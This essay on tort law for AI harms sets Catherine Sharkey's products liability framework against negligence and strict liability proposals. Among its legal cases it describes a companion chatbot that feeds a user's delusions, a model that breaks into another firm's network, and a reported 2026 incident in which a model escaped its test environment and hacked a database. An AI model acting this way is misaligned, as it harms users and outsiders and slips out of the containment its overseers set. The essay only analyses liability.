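# Catherine Sharkey's products liability approach and its rivals in the AI liability debate

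## Sharkey's proposal and the tort law it builds on

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have developed most of it case by case. Companies have put artificial intelligence (AI) into cars, medical devices and chatbots. Courts have to decide which existing rules apply when such a system hurts someone, and legislatures have to decide whether to write new ones. These decisions determine who pays and what the victim must prove, and they affect how much companies spend on safety.

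Catherine Sharkey, a tort scholar at New York University, argues that the best available tool is products liability (the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products), working alongside a regulator. Her proposal draws throughout on the economic theory of accidents developed by Guido Calabresi, whom she studied under and later clerked for. NYU Law's *Catherine Sharkey wins lifetime achievement award in field of tort law* lists her as an adviser to the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

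### How products liability grew

Products liability combines two older ideas, negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies even when the defendant took all reasonable care. In a products case, the court judges the product rather than the defendant's conduct, which it would judge in a negligence case. How strictly courts judge products has changed over time. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Sharkey (2024) describes the history of products liability as a series of responses to new technology.

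In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a product could usually sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. Under that rule, a driver who bought a Buick from a dealer could not sue Buick, because the driver's contract was with the dealer. New York's highest court dropped that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) and let the driver sue the manufacturer for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that precedents from the age of the stagecoach "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day".

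Mass production led to the next change, strict liability for defective products. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a non-binding but influential summary of the law, adopted it in section 402A in 1965. Under its consumer expectations test, a product is defective when it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The typical case at the time was a manufacturing defect, such as a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Strict liability made sense in such cases because the manufacturer was best placed to test its goods and could spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices, while the victim had little hope of proving which step in the factory had gone wrong.

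Plaintiffs then began to sue over products that were made as planned but had a design defect, a flaw in the plan itself that is present in every copy. The old reasons for strict liability applied less well to these defects, and most courts moved to a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective when its risks outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a safer alternative. The third Restatement, in 1998, went further and required plaintiffs to identify a reasonable alternative design, though Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement. Courts also judge missing warnings by what was reasonable.

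Modern products liability is strict mainly for manufacturing defects. For design defects it comes close to negligence, because the jury weighs the costs and benefits of a design much as it would weigh those of a precaution. This matters for AI because most complaints about a model concern something that every user's copy shares, and so resemble design claims. Geistfeld disputes the usual history in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, where he treats the link between section 402A and manufacturing defects as an assumption. In his view, the third Restatement built on that assumption and so discarded the consumer expectations test, which left a framework that doesn't account for how failures in AI software differ from malfunctions in physical goods. If he is right, courts have a stricter rule available for AI than the one Sharkey describes.

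### What counts as a product

Sharkey (2024) had set out her framework at greater length earlier that year in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, an essay for a Columbia University law journal, with medical regulation as the model. Any such framework needs a product, and AI does not fit that category easily, because courts have traditionally looked for a tangible object and have kept services, such as the work of doctors and architects, under negligence.

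Information falls between the two. A federal appeals court rejected products liability claims by readers who became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, because it regarded the book's content as ideas and expression. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had classed as products. Sharkey points to a recent parallel in which a person needed hospital treatment after an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom. She doubts that products liability should depend on whether the system's output looks more like a chart or a book.

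Sharkey instead proposes a functional test, in which courts ask whether the reasons for products liability apply, above all whether the thing is mass-produced and exposes many people to harm. She finds this reasoning in older cases. A court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product, partly because the operator sold them to a small group of customers and not to the general public. An Ohio court held that a one-of-a-kind swimming pool was not a product either, because its builder could not spread the cost of accidents over many sales. By this standard, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products, since the same underlying code reaches every user. An AI agent that a developer has tuned on one law firm's documents to imitate its work looks more like a service.

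The Lawfare essay ends with the suggestion that courts could skip deciding whether something is a product and instead ask who was best placed to prevent the harm, as a Florida court did when a pedestrian sued the ride-hailing company Lyft over an app that distracted a driver. The definition of a product would then depend on the same question that decides who pays, so a court that answered it wrongly would get both wrong. Courts have divided over whether social media platforms are products, and they now face the same question about chatbots. Sharkey has since moved away from a single answer. *Untangling AI Liability*, her 2026 article with Abraham, argues that treating every form of AI as a product would usually be unworkable.

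### The cheapest cost avoider

When a case involves a product, Sharkey wants the court to place liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. This idea comes from Calabresi. A company that has to pay for accidents will take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, so making the party with the cheapest precautions pay lowers the total cost of accidents and precautions.

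Sharkey thinks her approach has a special advantage for AI. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which is known as the "black box" problem. She argues that a court need not trace each output to one party and can instead ask whether the user or the developer was in the better position to prevent the harm. This helps with dividing responsibility but less with proof. The injured person must still show that the design was defective and that a safer one would probably have prevented the injury, and a model's opacity can make both harder to show.

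Her main authority is the Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Several manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work. They often delivered the equipment without the asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn. The Court held, six to three, that such makers could have a duty to warn. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion, which cites a book by Calabresi, reasoned that the equipment maker knows the finished product, while a parts maker may know only that its part could be used in many products. Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which cites the same book, replied that whoever makes a product, here the asbestos, is the "least-cost" avoider of its risks, and that sharing the duty weakens that maker's incentive to warn.

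Sharkey takes the shared vocabulary as a sign that courts have an established framework, even if they disagree about how to apply it. In the Lawfare essay she adds that looking for the cheapest cost avoider would make decisions more predictable. The case is poor evidence for predictability, because nine judges applied the same theory to the same facts and split over which party it identified. The dispute was about pumps and insulation, and everyone understood the danger far better than anyone understands the risks of a new AI model.

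The holding is also narrower than the use she makes of it. The Supreme Court required three things before a manufacturer has to warn:

- the product requires the added part in order to work as intended;
- the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses;
- the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger.

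The Court rejected a broader rule that would have required only that the maker could foresee the combination. It called its own rule "tightly cabined" and limited it to maritime law, where courts have long given sailors special protection. It sent the case back to the trial court without finding anyone liable.

Sharkey reads the decision to mean that a manufacturer may be liable for what others do later, "so long as the manufacturer had reason to be apprised" that they would do it. This reading is close to the foreseeability rule the Court rejected. Her example is an image generator whose developer learns that users are fine-tuning it (training it further) on child sexual abuse material to make deepfakes of minors. She suggests that the developer may have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards. But an image generator works without that material, so the first condition fails, and the users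 know what they are adding.

Ordinary prompts fit the Court's test better. The Court treated a product as requiring a part if the product would be useless without it, and a chatbot produces nothing until someone types a prompt. However, a chatbot doesn't require any particular dangerous prompt. Sharkey's extension to users and fine-tuners may be good policy, but a court that adopted it would be making new law.

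Two other duties in her framework have firmer support outside *DeVries*. The third Restatement recognizes a duty to warn after sale when the seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk. Sharkey concludes that a developer must keep checking its model for risks after release, even if it tested the model beforehand. The California Supreme Court has also held that the reasons for strict products liability apply to suppliers of components as well as makers of finished goods. The developer of a general-purpose model could therefore be liable for a defect in the model even if the victim used another company's app.

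### Lawsuits as a source of information

Sharkey ranks the exchange between lawsuits and regulation first among the advantages of products liability. She calls liability "information-forcing", meaning that it pushes companies to find and reveal the risks of what they sell. A company that expects to pay for dangers it should have discovered has a reason to keep testing. Lawsuits by people who have been harmed also reveal risks that regulators can then write rules about. Tort law serves this purpose during what she calls a "transitional" period, when nobody yet knows enough to design good rules in advance. She quotes the then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who said that the leading AI companies wanted regulation but had no good suggestions about how to do it.

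Sharkey's historical parallel is fracking, where early regulators knew little about the danger to groundwater and a hasty rule could have locked in mistakes. She does not identify a fracking lawsuit whose findings ended up in a regulation, so the example supports her point about uncertainty better than her point about information. Drugs support both points. Clinical trials cannot show how a medicine will affect a much larger and more varied population, and in a passage she quotes, the Supreme Court said that state tort suits "uncover unknown drug hazards" that the FDA lacks the resources to find alone.

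Ramakrishnan raises a serious objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A developer's record of a dangerous test result can become a plaintiff's strongest evidence, which gives the company a reason to run fewer tests. Sharkey would presumably answer that a company is also liable for risks it should have known about. That answer works only if a court can tell, years later, which tests a careful developer would have run.

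Recent lawsuits do send signals to lawmakers. Calvert (2026) says in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that Florida's case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, draws legislators' attention to alleged problems with chatbots whether or not the state wins. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble their earlier ones against Meta. But these are allegations by state officials, and Sharkey's theory depends on evidence that emerges as injured people pursue their cases.

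Insurers are the last part of the mechanism. They see claims from many companies at once, and Sharkey expects them to pass on what they learn, both through premiums and through "coaching" on how to reduce risk. Her AI example is IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. Its maker carries malpractice insurance and covers the physicians who use the program. She finds it curious that the policy is malpractice insurance rather than products liability insurance, and she leaves open whether a real market for insuring AI harm will develop.

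### The medical model

Sharkey uses the FDA as her working example of a regulator and tort law operating together. The agency reviews many medical devices before sale, some far more thoroughly than others. For full premarket approval, it decides whether a device is reasonably safe and effective, which takes about 1,200 hours on average. On the streamlined route, it checks only whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which takes about 20 hours. Sharkey uses this contrast to explain when approval should protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. Few devices get the longer review. In 2005, according to the Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by the short route and gave full approval to 32.

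*Riegel* concerned preemption, in which federal law or regulation displaces state law claims. A catheter with full FDA approval burst in a patient's artery during heart surgery after his doctor inflated it past the pressure on its label. The Supreme Court held that a 1976 statute barred his claims under New York law, because a state court would in effect be adding safety requirements to those the FDA had already set. Devices from the streamlined route don't get this protection, because the FDA has never formally judged their safety.

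From this Sharkey builds a general rule, the "agency reference" model. A court lets a lawsuit go ahead if it raises evidence of a risk the regulator has not weighed, but finds it preempted if it only reopens a balance the regulator has already struck. This gives manufacturers a reason to report new dangers promptly, because they are protected only for risks the agency has weighed. The rule is more generous to victims than *Riegel*, where the Court barred challenges to a fully approved device without stating an exception for new evidence.

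Sharkey's two 2024 essays differ on how strictly regulators should review AI before release. In the Columbia essay, she wants the FDA to shift effort from approving AI devices before sale to monitoring them afterwards, because the devices can change with use. She welcomes lighter early review partly because it leaves "ample room" for lawsuits. In the Lawfare essay, she asks for "stringent" review before release, combined with litigation after it.

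Lawsuits and strict standards can work in sequence, with lawsuits first, while knowledge is thin, and strict standards once there is something to base them on. They are also compatible if the model is drug regulation, which requires demanding trials before approval and, as Sharkey notes, has no express preemption clause like the one for devices. But they conflict over how a regulator should divide its time today. That choice matters because, under her preemption rule, the more the agency examines before release, the fewer lawsuits survive to produce information.

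The history behind the 1976 statute also offers evidence both for and against Sharkey's theory. The statute followed the failure of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that was linked to serious infections and several deaths and led to thousands of tort claims. Congress acted after the lawsuits, as her theory predicts. But as the Supreme Court recounts, many people took the episode as proof that tort law could not manage dangerous devices, and the device had already injured users by the time Congress acted.

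### Two invented cases

Two hypothetical accidents help compare Sharkey's proposal with its rivals. Both involve a developer, the company that trains an AI model. The first also involves a deployer, the company that builds the model into a service for users.

In the *chatbot case*, a deployer runs a companion app on another firm's model. The app encourages a user's delusion, and the user is injured. In the *internal-use case*, a developer uses a model only in-house, and the model breaks into another company's network and causes loss.

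Neither is far-fetched. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit that resembles the first, except that OpenAI both trained the model and runs the chatbot. On the second, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to give them more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

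The companion app is a product under Sharkey's rules because the deployer offers the same software to the public. The model inside it is probably a product too. If the developer had adapted the model for this deployer alone, the developer could try to argue that its work was a custom service, but the app would still reach a mass market.

The user would then have to show a defect, most likely in the design. The user might argue that the app could have stopped agreeing with delusional statements, or directed the user to sources of help, without losing much of its value as a companion. A jury applying the risk-utility test would weigh the injuries such a change would prevent against its drawbacks, including the harmless conversations it would interrupt. The user could also claim that the company should have warned of the danger.

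Choosing the cheapest cost avoider is harder. The user is a weak candidate because a deluded person is badly placed to guard against the delusion. The deployer knows it is selling companionship, sets the app's personality and can see patterns across conversations. The developer can use training to correct its model's tendency to flatter users, and that one correction would reach every app built on the model.

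The majority's reasoning in *DeVries* favors suing the deployer, who knows the finished product, while Gorsuch's favors suing the developer if the flaw was in the model from the start. Sharkey's rule on components would let the user sue both, and the court would decide which of them could have prevented the injury more cheaply.

Later events could settle much of this. If other users had already reported similar conversations, any company that knew of the reports would have had a duty to investigate and warn. And if no federal agency had reviewed the app, the claim would go ahead under Sharkey's rule, because there would be no earlier judgment about the app's risks for the lawsuit to contradict.

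Her 2024 essays give less guidance on the internal-use case. Sharkey describes products liability as attaching after a company releases a product into the marketplace, usually for physical injury or property damage, and this developer did not release one. The victim's not being a customer is not a major obstacle, since even a pedestrian can sue a carmaker.

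## Negligence as the main alternative

Negligence covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injuring other people, so it can apply even to a developer that uses its AI only internally and never puts a product on the market. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because courts have not settled whether software is a product. Even so, he finds that most scholars of AI liability want something stricter or more specialized.

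### Two early proposals

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, made one of the first proposals in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). It covers machines that take over work people used to do, such as driving. If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would replace strict liability with negligence and compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done. His aim is to prevent accidents. He expects automated cars to crash less often than human drivers, so making suppliers pay for every crash could delay a technology that saves lives.

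Sharkey replied in 2024 that Abbott underrates products liability. Most courts judge designs by the risk-utility test, which already resembles negligence. Products liability can also demand more than human-level safety. If consumers come to expect self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers, a car that merely matches a good driver could be defective. A car could also be defective if its maker passed up a design change that would have slightly reduced the risk across a whole fleet. These replies are in some tension, because the more the design test resembles negligence, the less a victim gains from it.

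Abbott's proposal is also stricter than the term "negligence" suggests. In an ordinary negligence case, the court judges the company's conduct. Abbott would have it judge the machine's, so the supplier would pay if the machine drove worse than a careful person, however careful the supplier had been. Ramakrishnan therefore treats the proposal as a form of vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for torts their employees commit at work.

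Bryan Choi would hold AI developers to a professional standard similar to the one in medical malpractice law, which compares doctors with competent members of their profession and does not make them pay for every bad outcome. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he argues that designing AI, like practicing medicine, is socially valuable work that requires subjective judgments, which can end in harm. He objects that products liability treats an AI system as "a discrete entity or object" and plays down the human work behind it.

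Sharkey answers that a plaintiff in a products case could point to that work, including how a developer cleaned its training data, chose its hyperparameters (the settings that control training) or tested the model. She adds that manufacturing defects often come from human error, but that point helps less with AI, where most complaints concern the design.

Choi's standard has a different weakness because malpractice law relies heavily on a profession's customs, and AI development has few settled ones. If the whole field tests too little, a developer who tests as little as everyone else may meet the standard. In her reply to Abbott, Sharkey quotes an essay on software security by Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, who credit products liability with "forward-looking proactivity rather than backward-looking conventionalism". Their criticism of conventionalism applies more to Choi's proposal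 than to Abbott's.

Sharma (2025) has since taken up the professional model, arguing that if AI engineering were a profession, "basic errors" in a system for life-or-death use would be malpractice, and engineers would hesitate to sell shoddy tools to hospitals. Until such a profession exists, courts would have to take professional standards largely from the companies they are judging.

### Harm without a sale

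Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* describes Sharkey as probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI. The article is about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents, while much of the earlier writing was about self-driving cars and medical devices.

He objects first to the scope of products liability, which applies to those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". A developer can cause serious harm without doing either. His examples include the following:

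- An insider steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from a developer with poor security and uses the model to kill people.
- A foreign adversary intercepts the weights on their way to a government agency for classified testing.
- A developer gives a copy to an outside tester without proper checks, and a malicious employee of the tester misuses it.
- A developer publishes the weights for no commercial reason, and the model induces a teenager to self-harm.
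- A developer uses a model in-house as a sales agent on message boards, where it confirms a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother.

Negligence can cover all of these, although courts sometimes make exceptions on policy grounds. A useful precedent for theft is a 2008 decision in which Florida's highest court recognized a duty to guard anthrax against people who might steal it and kill with it. Ramakrishnan notes that Weil makes the same point about scope but uses it to argue for strict liability.

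Courts could try to extend products liability to fill the gap. Some states already apply it to leased goods, and it arguably covers a developer that gives its weights away to increase demand for something else it sells. But the doctrine also makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable for a defect. If it covered non-commercial releases, a hobbyist who put a free model into an app could be liable for a flaw in the model. Courts could exempt the hobbyist, but each exception would make the law less predictable, and predictability is one of the advantages Sharkey claims for her approach.

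This objection shows that products liability cannot be the only rule for AI. The objection doesn't apply when a company sells a model, and Ramakrishnan accepts that products liability could supplement negligence.

### What a jury has to decide

Ramakrishnan has another objection that applies even to models on sale. Programmers write ordinary software through many conscious decisions, but the training process sets a model's weights, and no engineer picks them. Developers do choose the procedures, such as what data to use, how long to test and what to monitor after release. Ramakrishnan fears that jurors who are told to judge a finished product will pay too little attention to these procedures. He quotes two of California's standard jury instructions, which differ as follows:

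| | Design defect (risk-utility) | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do the benefits of the design outweigh its risks? | Did the defendant act as a reasonably careful person would have? |
| What the plaintiff must prove | The defendant made, distributed or sold the product; the plaintiff suffered harm; the design was a substantial factor in the harm | The defendant failed to use reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
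| What the defendant must prove | The benefits outweigh the risks | Nothing on this question |
| What the jury weighs | How serious and likely the harm was; whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and its disadvantages | How a careful person would have acted in the same situation |

If a developer cut its safety testing short, the plaintiff's lawyer can argue exactly that under the negligence instruction. The design instruction would require the lawyer to recast the complaint as a claim about the model's design, and perhaps to describe an alternative design that nobody knows how to specify.

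But the design instruction gives California plaintiffs a large advantage. Once they have proved the three facts in the table, the company loses unless it proves that the benefits outweigh the risks. Most states put that burden on the plaintiff. A California plaintiff who doesn't know how a model works might therefore prefer the design claim, even though its wording fits AI badly. Plaintiffs can usually bring both claims, and the jury would then hear both instructions.

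Sharkey's reply to Choi also applies here, because evidence about testing can support a design claim. It only partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern, which is about what jurors will notice rather than what evidence a court will admit.

He also thinks products liability gives too much weight to consumers. A foundation model can injure people who have never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and a test based on what users expect is a poor guide to what those people are owed. He would look instead to the expectations of society as a whole. He cautions, though, that the case against classifying models as products is "by no means dispositive".

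### Ramakrishnan's changes to negligence

Negligence also has gaps, and Ramakrishnan proposes two changes. One would widen the duty of care. Negligence mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations that cause severe distress, the victim may recover nothing. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to guard against model behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did it. Courts could also base the duty on clear expectations of safety.

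The other change concerns proof. A plaintiff normally has to show what the developer did wrong, which can require costly experts and a long search through company records. Under Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction" rule, a plaintiff could reach a jury by showing that the model behaved badly enough, and the jury could infer carelessness from that behavior. Courts already allow a similar inference for some accidents that rarely happen when people are careful. The plaintiff would still have to prove injury and causation. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

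Ramakrishnan offers several definitions of a malfunction. It could be behavior that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, behavior that violates clear social expectations, or behavior that departs from the developer's specific intentions. He would also let courts begin without a definition, as they did with "defect" in the early years of products liability.

Both changes borrow from products liability, which already has a malfunction doctrine and a test based on expectations. The two positions therefore overlap. Sharkey's design test works much like negligence, and Ramakrishnan's version of negligence would work more like products liability when a model fails badly. Even his stronger malfunction rule helps plaintiffs less than California's design instruction, which shifts the burden of proof without requiring any particular kind of bad behavior.

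He is still open to strict products liability for egregious behavior, such as actively confirming psychotic delusions, because such behavior is strong evidence of negligence and a strict rule might compensate victims more reliably. He writes that extending products liability to AI models "may be warranted, on balance".

### Does liability bring risks to light?

Ramakrishnan and Sharkey disagree most sharply about information. Sharkey's claim that liability is information-forcing assumes that a company does better by looking for dangers than by ignoring them. Her main evidence comes from drugs, where some risks emerge only after a product goes on sale.

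Ramakrishnan thinks a company may do better by not testing for dangers, because plaintiffs can use the results against it. The results may show that the company knew of the danger, which can bring punitive damages on top of compensation. The company can cite its testing as proof of care, but it may still decide that the tests are too risky to run.

He draws on legal scholarship about toxic substances. A person who blames a chemical for an illness must prove that the chemical can cause it, which is very hard if nobody has studied the chemical. Wendy Wagner described the incentive this gives manufacturers not to test their products in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). In the same year, Margaret Berger explained why a company might rationally conclude that testing and disclosure were against its interests.

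AI developers face a version of this choice when they release a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims of a later cyberattack will struggle to prove that the attacker used that model. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury could find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

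The evidence from drugs supports Sharkey's theory less than it appears to. The FDA requires trials before a drug goes on sale, so lawsuits add to knowledge that regulation has already forced companies to produce. Her theory depends on lawsuits producing information in the "transitional" period before such regulation exists. Chemicals are a closer parallel, since companies have long been able to sell most of them without anything like a drug trial. Ramakrishnan makes a related point about AI, where developers have no comparable regulator pushing them to test.

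Some of the evidence he cites supports Sharkey, however. In a study of car recalls, Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that private lawyers helped start them through their own investigations. Reynolds partly credits the risk-utility test, because plaintiffs have to hire engineers to examine the design. In lawsuits over suicides linked to ChatGPT, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

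These lawsuits reveal what went wrong after people have been hurt, whereas Ramakrishnan worries about tests that companies never run. Both effects could be real, and experience with drugs, chemicals and cars does not show which would be larger for AI. The disagreement affects when regulation should arrive. Sharkey expects early lawsuits to teach regulators what to require. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to start checking developers' testing as soon as possible, because until then the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look for problems.

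### Sharkey's position in 2026

Sharkey's view had changed by February 2026, when she and Kenneth Abraham, another tort scholar, posted *Untangling AI Liability*. They argue that a single rule for all AI will be unworkable "more often than not". They reject treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service under negligence, and granting general immunity like the protection Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites for what their users post. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or rules written by legislatures, depending on the setting and the type of harm. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of the article, some harms would lead to no liability.

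They think existing standards are adequate for early cases about self-driving cars and chatbots. A court can ask whether the company acted reasonably or whether the design was defective, or apply intentional torts such as defamation and invasion of privacy. They argue that the "black box" problem is no obstacle where liability depends on outcomes. A court can decide that a car should have braked sooner without reconstructing how its software made the decision.

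This is a change for Abraham too. In a 2019 article with Robert Rabin, which Ramakrishnan quotes, he argued that the complexity of highly automated vehicles would put "overwhelming stress" on traditional tort law.

Sharkey still holds much of her 2024 position, including that tort law can handle AI with little adjustment and that regulators and insurers have a role. In 2024 she called a products liability approach "the most promising", but she now treats it as one of several rules, including negligence, the approach she had defended it against. The change has roots in her earlier Lawfare essay, which suggested that an AI agent tuned for one law firm was closer to a service than a product.

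The new position largely answers the objection about scope, because negligence can cover stolen weights and internal use without stretching products liability. The drawback is that courts must first decide which rule applies, and a company that expects to lose under one rule will argue for another. Identifying the cheapest cost avoider won't settle which rule applies, because it determines who should pay but not what the victim must prove. Abraham and Sharkey acknowledge the difficulty. They write that tort law has moved over centuries from many separate rules toward a more uniform standard of care, and they are asking courts to go the other way. They call it "the critical question" whether courts can do so for what looks like one subject.

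### The invented cases under negligence

In the chatbot case, the ordinary duty of care applies if the user's injury is physical. The user would have to show that the deployer or developer was careless. The deployer might have ignored complaints or failed to monitor long conversations, and the developer might have skipped tests of how the model responds to delusional users.

Under negligence, the developer and the deployer would each be liable only for their own conduct, whereas both could be liable for the same defect under a products claim. If the deployer's changes to the model caused the problem and the developer had no reason to expect them, the developer would probably not be liable. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example, in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a model and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay.

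His malfunction rule would help this user, because confirming a psychotic delusion is one of his examples of a malfunction. The user could reach a jury without expert evidence of carelessness. An app that was merely too agreeable would be a harder case.

Causation could still be difficult to prove, because the user must show that the carelessness led to the injury, for instance that more testing would have produced a safer app. The companies may blame an existing mental illness, as OpenAI has done in the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager. But courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), an opinion by Sharkey's teacher Calabresi, by then a federal judge. Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident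 happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

The internal-use case closely resembles a real incident that Ramakrishnan recounts. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. The victim of such a break-in could argue that the developer failed to isolate the model, limit its access or monitor its activity.

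The main obstacle is that courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. A break-in can cost a company a great deal in lost business and investigations without damaging anything physical. Existing negligence law therefore closes only part of the gap that products liability leaves. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would close more of it, because breaking into the network would be a crime if a person did it. His malfunction rule would let the victim reach a jury by proving that the model broke in.

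Negligence is harder to apply to a careful developer. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. Ramakrishnan would answer that running a model at all can be negligent if the remaining risk is too great. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. But if the jury finds that the developer took proper precautions and the remaining risk was worth taking, the developer pays nothing and the company it harmed bears the loss.

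## Strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic risk

Negligence and products liability both make a company pay after an accident, but a company can't pay more than it has. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from that limit. His 2024 essay in the magazine Noema, *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. A worse disaster would cost the company no more, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to limit harm beyond that point. Nobody could sue if the disaster left no survivors or no working courts.

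Weil calls such risks uninsurable and wants developers to pay for them in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that its developer can pay for, and the accident shows that something far worse could have happened, the developer would pay for both the harm and the larger risk it took.

Weil has shifted the emphasis of his proposal from punitive damages toward strict liability. The abstract of his 2024 draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024), led with punitive damages and listed strict liability among several further changes. He has since retitled the article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the Oregon Law Review will publish it in 2027. A separate manuscript from July 2026, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, argues for strict liability.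 But he has kept the other parts of the proposal. In a February 2026 talk, he presented a framework that combined strict liability, required insurance and punitive damages (announced in Harvard College 2026).

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow because courts look at how carefully someone did something and rarely at whether it was worth doing. Weil writes that if he hits someone with his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip justified the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests could escape liability even if its engineers knew that the model's safeguards were unlikely to hold.

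He doesn't think products liability solves this, because the test for most design defect claims is close to negligence. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safer, the victim may lose under either rule. Products liability also doesn't cover models that a developer never distributes.

Weil would instead use an existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the resulting injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution. Under the third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it meets two conditions:

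- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care;
- it is not in common use.

Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it requires so much computing power. Courts would then have to decide whether it is dangerous enough for strict liability, unless a legislature settled the question first.

Ramakrishnan thinks that running a model at all can be negligent, and quotes a British judge in a 1951 case about a woman hit by a cricket ball. The judge said that if a club can't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't play there. The woman lost because the judges considered the risk very small. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. The companies say they took reasonable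 precautions, so Weil's argument is strongest where a developer did take them and someone was hurt anyway.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities has doctrinal problems of its own. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to the people who use them. This objection has little force against a developer that runs a model for its own purposes, which is much closer to blasting. Building powerful models also becomes harder to call uncommon as more companies do it.

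### Insurance that grows with capabilities

Weil would also have legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance both to train an advanced model and to deploy it, as he explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the 2024 draft. The required coverage would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities, which would have to be predicted before training but could be measured before deployment. A company that couldn't get an affordable policy would not be allowed to train or deploy the model. Weil reasons that executives may underrate the danger, while an insurer with its own money at stake should be more cautious.

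However, an insurer pays nothing beyond the policy limit, so ordinary coverage gives it no more reason than the developer has to worry about the largest disasters. The insurer would have a stronger reason if it also had to cover punitive damages. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against those, so the statute would have to change that rule too.

### Sizing the punitive damages

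Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause, as he puts it in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*punitive damages = (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) ÷ chance of a payable accident*

To use invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, and courts value each life at $10 million. The disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion. Suppose the model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the developer bear the $1 billion in advance, a court would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because the developer has only a 1-in-100 chance of having to pay.

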